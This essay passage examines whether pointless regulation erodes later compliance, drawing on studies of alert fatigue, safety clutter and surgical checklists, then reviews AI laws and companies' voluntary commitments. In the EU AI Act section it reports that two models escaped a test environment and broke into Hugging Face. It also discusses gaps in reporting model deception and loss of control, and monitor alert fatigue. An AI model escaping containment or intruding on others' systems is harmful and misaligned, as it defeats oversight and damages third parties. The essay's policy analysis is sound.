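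Symbolic compliance is formal compliance that a company has made a permanent part of its organization. A company might learn to do this from a pointless rule, since all it can do with such a rule is satisfy the text. It would hire people who are good at producing documents and judge them by whether the regulator accepts their work. When a serious rule arrived, managers would probably give it to the same people, who would reuse the same templates.

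A habit like this could outlast the staff who resented the early rule, because a template stays in use until somebody replaces it. The formula leaves out this kind of harm because it starts with a loss of willingness, and this harm can occur without one.

Edelman's case doesn't show that pointless rules teach companies to comply symbolically, because the law in question, the Civil Rights Act, was a serious one. She attributed employers' symbolic response to the law being vague and weakly enforced. Companies with no experience of regulatory theater might therefore respond symbolically to a vague safety law, and even companies with plenty of it might do real work to comply with a precise one. Edelman also recognized that an office created for show can do some good, because its staff may push for real change.

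Nobody appears to have shown that symbolic compliance with a pointless rule makes a company more likely to comply symbolically with another rule. The nearest evidence includes a study of paper mills, described by Carrigan and Harrington, in which mills that broke water pollution or workplace safety rules were also more likely to break air pollution rules. In another study, steel plants complied more often if the same company's other plants had complied the year before. Some companies are evidently more inclined than others to obey rules in general. But old equipment or poor management could explain these patterns, and neither study shows that experience with one rule changed how a company treated another.

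One study suggests that inspecting one part of a company can improve safety in other parts. More OSHA inspections were associated with fewer working days lost to injury, even in parts of the organization that inspectors hadn't visited. The inspections may have led managers to look for hazards elsewhere.

Researchers could better test whether companies develop bad habits under pointless rules by comparing American states. Suppose one state had required manufacturers to file a useless annual safety plan, a similar state had not, and a federal safety rule later applied to both. Researchers could compare the plans manufacturers filed under the federal rule and their accident rates before and after it. If manufacturers in the first state filed equally good plans but reduced accidents less, that would be evidence that filing useless plans had accustomed them to complying only on paper.

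## How engineers and other professionals treat rules they think useless

People still have to run the tests and fill in the forms, whatever a company's templates look like. A useless rule can make them worse at following an important one, even if they respect the law as much as ever. It may take up time and patience that the important rule needs, and people who keep getting false alarms may stop paying attention to alarms.

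### A limited supply of effort

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of complying against the benefit they saw for themselves. According to Beautement and colleagues, each person has a limited "compliance budget" and complies less once it is used up. Employers should therefore use it where compliance matters most.

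Suppose an engineer has 20 hours to complete five required checks before a model's release. Four take four hours each, and the fifth, a test for dangerous abilities, takes eight, for a total of 24. Two of the four-hour checks are forms that reduce no risk, but the company's software blocks the release until she completes them. Nobody can easily tell how thoroughly she ran the test, so she finishes the four shorter checks and spends the remaining four hours on the test, half of what it needs. If the company dropped one of the useless forms, she would have the full eight hours.

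This engineer may not resent the forms. She is short of time, and a useful four-hour check would have taken just as much time away from the test, though it would have achieved something. Thinking the forms are pointless makes things worse if she runs out of patience before she runs out of time. An hour on a form she thinks worthless may use up more patience than an hour on a sensible check. If each hour on the forms felt like two, the four shorter checks would feel like 24 hours of work, and she would have no patience left for the test.

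Unlike contempt, a shortage of time affects a later rule only if the early one is still in force. If a legislature repeals the forms before it requires the test, the engineer immediately regains the hours she spent on them. Her employer could also relieve the shortage by hiring a second engineer. Amodei's complaint about rigid requirements concerns this kind of shortage, which can do harm even if *L*, the loss of willingness, is zero. The amount of harm is unclear because the 17 interviews provide some evidence of how employees reason but don't measure their budgets.

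Some employees respond to an impractical rule by inventing a replacement. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, criticized organizations that still manage security by forbidding things and punishing people who do them anyway. Kirlappos and Sasse later used the term "shadow security" for measures that employees devise when the official ones get in the way of their work. For example, an employee whose client can't open the company's encrypted drive might put a password on the file and email it. She has broken the rule but is still trying to protect the file. However, the security team doesn't know what she did and can't check whether it was safe.

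### Safety clutter

In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and other activities that people carry out in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. They traced it to duplication, excessive detail, and applying rules outside their proper setting, as when office staff must follow the same protocols as field workers in dangerous jobs. Clutter builds up because organizations readily add tasks after an accident but seldom have an occasion to remove any.

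Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), studied the problem in construction through focus groups with 29 safety professionals and about 200 hours of observation at 11 sites. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary from the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, reports that one participant spent more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms, and that one crew sat through the same information about hazards in three meetings on the same day. An electrician complained, "I do a lot of paper rather than focusing on my actual work."

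Raheemy and colleagues argue that safety clutter lies in how people carry out a safety activity, so the same briefing can protect workers at one firm and waste their time at another. They cite research that attributes clutter partly to overlapping regulations and partly to companies that produce documents to defend themselves. A legislature could therefore write a sensible rule that a company, trying to protect itself, turns into three overlapping forms. Engineers who see only the forms may then blame the law, even though repealing it might not get rid of them.

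Raheemy and colleagues also cite research suggesting that too much compliance work can make people cynical about safety initiatives in general. That would be spillover, but they didn't test for it. They accept that researchers need more evidence to say that clutter causes serious injuries. Their own evidence shows that workers think they are losing time, which supports the idea that effort is limited more than the idea that contempt spreads.

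### Alarms that are usually false

Doctors get many warnings they consider useless. For example, hospital software alerts them when two drugs may interact dangerously, and they can usually override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies, reports an average override rate of 79.8% for these alerts.

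Overriding an alert can be the right decision, for instance when it warns against combining two drugs that the patient has safely taken together for years. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A high override rate may therefore mean only that the software gives bad advice. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue measurably. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

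*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why doctors ignore alerts. One is overload, where doctors get too many alerts at once to pick out the important ones. The other is habituation, where they respond less to an alert the more often they see it. The researchers analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

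The results mostly supported overload. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. If the first relationship is causal, adding reminders can eventually reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician accepts 30% of reminders when she gets two per visit:

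| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 60 |
| 3 | 21% | 63 |
| 4 | 15% | 59 |
| 5 | 10% | 51 |

In this example, the fourth and fifth reminders do harm even if both give good advice. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who already received different numbers of reminders, rather than varying the number in an experiment. Clinicians who get more reminders may have patients with more complicated problems, and the researchers could adjust for this only roughly. They also mention an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override.

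*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers who triggered more alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys also overrode a larger share of them. Over three years, prescribers who triggered no more than 20 of these alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while those who triggered more overrode 90.5%. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate, so the prescribers seem to have dismissed many warnings they should have heeded. But overriding alerts may also lead to more alerts, because a doctor who ignores a warning and keeps prescribing the drug will trigger the warning again.

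If alerts lose their effect because there are too many, a shorter list should work better. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a hospital that limited its alerts to 150 drugs that doctors often prescribed and often got wrong. Doctors overrode only 15% of 18,666 alerts. We don't know whether they would have overridden a larger share if the list had been longer.

There is less evidence that responses to an alert decline over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of them. That reminder was about flu shots, which more patients had probably received elsewhere by later in the season. However, they also describe a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

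Doctors can ignore most alerts without feeling contempt for them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond about as often as responding is useful. If one alert in five matters, a doctor might respond to about one in five. But if she can't tell which ones matter, she will miss about four fifths of the important ones.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings offer a test of whether false alarms make people respond less to warnings they get only occasionally. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 onward. After adjusting for other differences, it estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

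Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found no such effect on what people say they do. The actual false-alarm rate in a respondent's county did not predict whether they said they took protective action, such as sheltering. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take such action. Earlier survey research had found that the actual rate did predict people's responses, so the question isn't settled.

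*Cry Wolf Effect?*, a fairly large study with four surveys and 4,162 participants, suggests why false alarms might do little harm. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates. People who don't know how unreliable warnings are can't deliberately discount them for that reason.

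This makes the result on deaths harder to explain. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or perhaps tornadoes that are hard to forecast are also more dangerous. The studies also measured different things, survey answers in some and casualties in others.

The evidence of fatigue may be stronger among doctors because they get reminders so often. The typical clinician in New York got more than 4,000 a year, while a household may get only a few tornado warnings. A safety report that an engineer writes twice a year is about as infrequent as the tornado warnings, so although she may resent it, she is unlikely to stop noticing it.

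### Do people also tune out other alarms?

The tornado studies, the trial-recruitment alerts and the kidney alerts each concern repeated warnings of one kind, so they can't show whether experience with one rule affects compliance with a different, later rule. The results on overload come closer, because a doctor may get several different reminders at one visit. But those reminders arrive together, so the useless ones could be taking up her attention during the visit without affecting what she does a year later.

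Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode more than 99% of drug alerts, but each extra drug alert per visit went with a 91% higher rate of accepting reminders about recommended care. The researchers warn that this could be because patients who take many drugs need more care. Still, it is the opposite of what we would expect if useless alerts made people ignore alerts in general.

A hospital group in Singapore tried to cut useless alerts by redesigning or removing seven that interrupted staff (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records*, 2023). Some of these had prompted nurses to review patients' allergies, although nurses had no authority to do so in the records system. Interruptions fell from about 297,000 a month in 2018 to 120,000 in 2021, and the share that staff acted on rose from 8% to 54.7%.

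Part of that rise is automatic, because removing alerts that nobody acted on raises the average. But Ng and colleagues report that staff also became more likely to act on alerts that the hospital group had not redesigned. This is the best evidence here that useless rules reduce compliance with other rules. It also suggests that the harm is reversible, so *t*, the share of the loss that lasts, would be small once the useless rule is gone.

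The comparison is weak. The number of alert types rose from 54 to 360 over the same period, so most of the ones that weren't redesigned were new. The new ones had also gone through a stricter approval process and may have been better. The published figures also contradict each other. Before the changes, staff reportedly acted on 32.6% of about 241,000 monthly alerts from the seven types that the group later redesigned, or about 79,000, but on only 8% of all 297,000 alerts, or about 24,000.

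### The surgical checklist

A useful procedure may become theater when an authority requires it. The best-known possible example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. It has the operating team pause before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, to discuss matters such as how much blood the patient might lose. In an eight-city trial published in 2009, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the checklist.

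Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Yet hospitals across the province reported using a checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

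Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the WHO checklist, argued on the blog The Incidental Economist that surgical teams may have ticked the boxes without having the discussions. When the United Kingdom made the checklist compulsory, hospitals there also reported almost universal use, but observers found that teams followed the critical steps in only 9% of cases. If Ontario's teams followed the steps as rarely, and the checklist cut deaths by 47% when used properly, it would have reduced total deaths by only about 4%. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, also doubted the hospitals' figures (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist).

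Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the checklist may explain their result, and mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell sharply among patients with a completed checklist but not among the others. This doesn't prove that careful use saves lives, because staff may have skipped the checklist in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

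Another possibility is that the checklist never worked as well as the first trial suggested. That trial compared hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without a control group, and the staff knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. Hospitals that saw improvements were also more likely to publish their results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. If the first trial overstated the benefit, we could learn little about compulsion from Ontario's experience.

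Gawande also argues that the Ontario study was too small and too short to detect a benefit. It measured outcomes from three to six months after each hospital adopted a checklist, and many of the operations, such as eye surgery, carry almost no risk of death. Urbach and colleagues reply that they had enough operations to detect an effect as large as earlier studies had found. Both have a point, because the margin of error rules out anything close to the 47% drop in deaths in the first trial, but not a drop of up to about 20%.

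A drop of that size would be consistent with results at US veterans' hospitals, which introduced the checklist with a day of team training. According to Gawande, their death rate fell by 18% compared with other hospitals, starting only after three months. Scotland had similar success with a multi-year program with local champions. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a relative fall of 36.6% in deaths after surgery there, with no similar improvement among patients who didn't have surgery. But the checklist was part of a wider safety program, so other measures may have contributed.

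Urbach and colleagues also tested whether enthusiasm mattered. They assumed that hospitals that adopted a checklist early were keener on it than those that waited until the reporting rule was about to start. If reluctance had made the checklist useless, the early hospitals should have done better, but they didn't. The date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since a keen hospital manager may have reluctant surgeons. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that compulsion ruined a procedure that worked for volunteers.

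The Ontario study covers compliance with only one rule, so it can't show that a useless checklist makes surgeons careless about the next safety rule. It does show that a regulator can learn little from reports of formal compliance. Enforcing the paperwork better might not help either. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* describes a Croatian hospital where an official letter, meetings with department heads and an audit raised the completeness of checklists from 78.3% to 94.7%. Those figures don't measure whether surgical teams discussed the risks any more than before.

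### Paperwork at technology companies

AI engineers also have to document their work, and they don't always know why. In a study published in 2022, Amy Heger and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to answer a standard set of questions about the data they used. The practitioners didn't connect the questions with making AI more responsible, although that is often the justification for asking them. They wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and to be automatic wherever possible.

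Explaining the purpose of the questions might therefore make the documentation better and less annoying. Automating the documentation is riskier. If software can list where the data came from, the engineer has more time for tests. But a risk assessment may be useful mainly because it makes the engineer think about what could go wrong, and software that fills it in would turn it into theater.

Managers may be less willing to follow compliance rules than the people who work for them. In *“Want to” Versus “Have to”*, Hofeditz, Nienaber and colleagues (2017) surveyed 119 employees in procurement and sales about their companies' compliance programs. Senior employees were less inclined to comply than junior ones, and their intention to comply depended more on intrinsic motivation. The researchers also cite a 2010 survey in which 43% of German executives said that the benefits of compliance management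 didn't justify the effort. If managers at AI companies think the same way about a safety rule, they may give engineers too little time to follow it properly. But procurement and sales staff may see compliance differently from engineers who worry about what their models could do.

For an AI company's occasional safety reports, limited effort is probably a bigger problem than habituation. Habituation could be the bigger problem for automatic monitors of AI models, which might flag thousands of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. Engineers could come to dismiss the warnings, much as doctors dismiss drug alerts, and miss the one that mattered, even if they had chosen to install the monitor themselves.

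## Which AI laws look like theater, and how companies have complied

None of the evidence so far has come from AI laws. Four are relevant to the argument: a New York City law on hiring software, the European Union's AI Act, and state laws in California and New York on the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of hiring software, published results, notice to candidates | July 5, 2023 | $1,500 per violation per day |
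| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also risk assessment, security and incident reports | August 2, 2025 (enforceable a year later) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

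### Local Law 144

Local Law 144 addresses discrimination by software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

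The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the tool's selection rate for that group divided by its rate for the group it selects most. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but not to improve it.

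For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

This may not be mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgment. An employer that counts the software's score as 60% of the decision and a recruiter's rating as 40% needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and counts each as 50% doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see how the employer weighs the score.

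Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many employers break the law. If only 18 of the 391 used software in a way the law covers, all 18 may have posted their audits, but if 180 did, nine in ten failed to post one. The researchers call this problem "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or may be hiding a bad result.

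Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City, so the law changed that company's behavior. Another employer posted an audit on its website with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software wasn't covered.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below it. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a lawyer might recommend this because a published report of bias could attract discrimination lawsuits, which may cost far more than a year of fines under Local Law 144 (at most $547,500 for a single continuing violation). An employer that reasons this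 way fears that publishing the audit would expose discrimination, which is what the city wanted, so it doesn't see the audit as pointless.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller examined the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the DCWP. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Because these companies had published audits, they were probably among the more willing to comply.

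Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare. In undated testimony, the DCWP had described its approach as "education-first" and mentioned that few people had complained. But applicants can't complain about being rejected by software if they don't know it happened.

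Employers may have concluded from the quiet enforcement that their risk is low, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warns them against that assumption. The agency has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If employers post many more audits once they expect an investigation, weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. But employers that have arranged their hiring to fall outside the law will still have no audits to post.

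As written, Local Law 144 comes close to theater, because an employer can fully comply without publishing an audit by giving its scoring software slightly less weight. If every employer did that, applicants would face nearly the same software and learn nothing about it, and more inspectors couldn't change that. If they all published audits instead, applicants and lawyers would learn which tools to distrust, and the law would be weak but informative, like the Toxics Release Inventory. The city could close much of this loophole by covering every employer that uses such software to screen people.

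Even the published audits can be misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between ratios for all jobs together and ratios for each job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software passes 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. Overall it passes 90 of each, for a perfect ratio of 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.5.

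People who do the audits also have doubts about them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with data reliability and with which groups the audits include. Their company sells software for these audits, so they have no obvious reason to criticize them.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

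The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to companies that don't sign too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and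 went far beyond the Act. He objected that it demanded too much, not that it would achieve nothing. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow down AI in Europe.

The EU's AI Office couldn't enforce these duties for the first year, until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

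There is little compliance record yet, but one incident has exposed a possible gap. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterward. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes these questions, which do not amount to a finding of a violation.

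It isn't clear that there was one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, a company could comply fully with the Act without telling the AI Office about a break-in like this one. The weakness would then be the law's scope, as with Local Law 144.

The duties on the most powerful models aren't theater, because a developer that looked hard for dangerous abilities and dealt with what it found would reduce the risk. A better criticism is that the AI Office may not be able to tell whether a developer has done so. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation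 results and computing power. Without such checks, a careless evaluation could produce as good a report as a careful one.

### What delay tells companies

The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule but postponed many of its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. Those rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that delayed them took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028, for those built into products.

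According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first. This is sensible, because a company that has to manage risk without knowing what the regulator will accept may just produce a lot of documents, and the delay could prevent that kind of theater.

But the delay also rewarded companies that hadn't prepared, because they faced no penalty and avoided the early spending of companies that had met the original deadline. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and makers of standalone systems got 16 months.

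Suppose that rushing to meet a deadline costs a company an extra €300,000, and that preparing for a deadline that then slips wastes €200,000. Waiting has the lower expected cost if the company thinks a delay is more than 60% likely. One postponement could raise its estimate above 60%, even if it considers the rule useful. In the formula, this would lower *G*, because the company would expect penalties to come late or not at all, like the parents in Haifa learning that the day-care center was lenient.

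Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same regulation expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. But most national governments were also late. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be the contact point for market surveillance, and only eight member states had done so by March 2026, 高 reports.

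Nobody seems to have measured what companies concluded from any of this. Local Law 144 also started after two delays, but its missing audits have too many other possible explanations to show what effect the delays had. Researchers could ask companies for their compliance budgets before and after July 2026. If companies that had prepared on time then put off work on other EU deadlines, that would be evidence that they had learned from the delay to wait.

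### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

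When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said that the requirements would formalize what it and many other leading developers already did. The law makes that existing practice harder to abandon, though it could be called theater because it seems to change nothing. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version with its reasons.

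This provision led to a public allegation within weeks. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI's framework promised safeguards for such models that the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

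The dispute shows how the law can be useful, because without a published framework outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the release. But it also shows how a company can weaken the law. If OpenAI's reading is right, the framework required less than outsiders had thought, and companies may now write theirs more cautiously. Dickens expected this problem with compulsory safety plans.

The law's reporting requirement may also miss many incidents. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and, in doing so, shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody.

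New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to agree to replace much of it with text modeled on California's law. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law doesn't apply until January 2027, so companies have no compliance record under it.

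Neither state law limits how dangerous a model may be, so a developer could comply with both and still release one that seriously alarmed its own engineers. But the information the laws produce would make it harder to do so quietly. Someone who thinks only binding limits reduce risk could still call these laws theater, and would be right if nobody ever acted on that information.

### Uselessness or cost?

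Companies may call a rule useless when they actually object to its cost. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI companies use safety techniques to influence or avoid regulation. In 2023, for example, OpenAI stressed that testing practices were immature. In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that the science of testing AI models was young, and that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think such arguments steer governments away from legal requirements and toward voluntary standards that the industry controls, but they don't claim that the techniques are useless.

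If companies cared only about cost, they would accept useless rules that are cheap to follow and fight useful ones that are expensive. Much of the record fits this prediction. Employers had reason to hide unfavorable audits because the audits might work. Meta objected to the burden of the Code, and European companies asked for more time. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars campaigning against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. That spending suggests the fund's backers expected the law to have some effect.

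Anthropic fits less well, because Amodei warned about safety theater but has also supported SB 53 and proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. These proposals would probably cost his company more than SB 53 does. He may be sincere, though strict rules can also help a large company if smaller rivals struggle to afford them.

A company that resists a useful rule because of its cost may respect the regulator as much as before, and it may well obey the next rule if the penalties are high enough. The argument that theater weakens later compliance depends on people sincerely thinking a rule achieves nothing. In the statements above, no company says that about an AI law already in force. The engineers who do the work may think so, but we can't learn that from their employers' public statements.

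### Looking for the predicted pattern

No study appears to have followed the same firms from an AI rule they scorned to a later, more serious one. There are too few developers of the most capable models for them to be good subjects. Even if Meta, which refused to sign the Code, complied worse with the RAISE Act than the companies that signed, the reason could be its lawyers, its business or a change of management. The laws also require similar documents, so a company that has written a framework for California has already done much of the work for New York, a benefit of the early rule that is part of *G*.

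Hiring law offers a better chance, since thousands of employers use hiring software and several states are regulating it one after another. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, effective October 1, 2027, that will require employers to notify applicants and employees when such software is a substantial factor in a decision. Researchers could choose several hundred employers that hire in Connecticut, including some that also hire in New York City. They would need software sellers' records to find out who uses the tools and how, because relying on employers' word would recreate the problem of null compliance.

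Before the Connecticut law takes effect, the researchers would ask hiring managers whether they think New York's audits achieve anything. They would also record how well each employer follows an older, unrelated employment law, because some employers dislike and neglect rules in general. Once the Connecticut law is in force, volunteers would apply for jobs and check whether they received accurate notices.

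If the argument is right, then among employers that have dealt with Local Law 144, those whose managers thought the audits pointless will comply less well in Connecticut than those whose managers thought them useful. To show that Local Law 144 did harm overall, researchers would also have to find that employers subject to it comply less well than similar employers that never were. Employers that were subject to it might comply better, since they already have auditors, lawyers and draft notices.

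Sending a notice is still a light duty, and an employer can do it without treating anyone more fairly. Illinois has a more serious rule, which since January 1, 2026, has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. Researchers could send Illinois employers pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and count how often the software advances each version. If employers that scorned New York's audits sent perfect notices in Connecticut but discriminated more in Illinois, their contempt would be weakening their compliance with the substantive rule.

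## Why AI companies keep or drop their voluntary safety commitments

AI companies have been making safety promises since 2023, so we know more about how well they keep those promises than about how well they obey AI laws. Nobody can fine a company for dropping a voluntary commitment. So if pointless procedures make people at these companies care less about safety rules, the companies will probably neglect their voluntary commitments before they break laws that carry penalties.

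### Three kinds of promise

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (have people probe them for dangers), protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognize AI-generated sound and images. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

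At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework by February 2025 and follow it. A framework sets out levels of risk and the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches each level.

The frameworks themselves are the third kind of promise. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have their own versions. These frameworks mainly promise that if a model can do something dangerous, the company will have a particular safeguard in place. A broken promise is therefore easier to spot than under the White House commitments, which include aims such as "advancing privacy".

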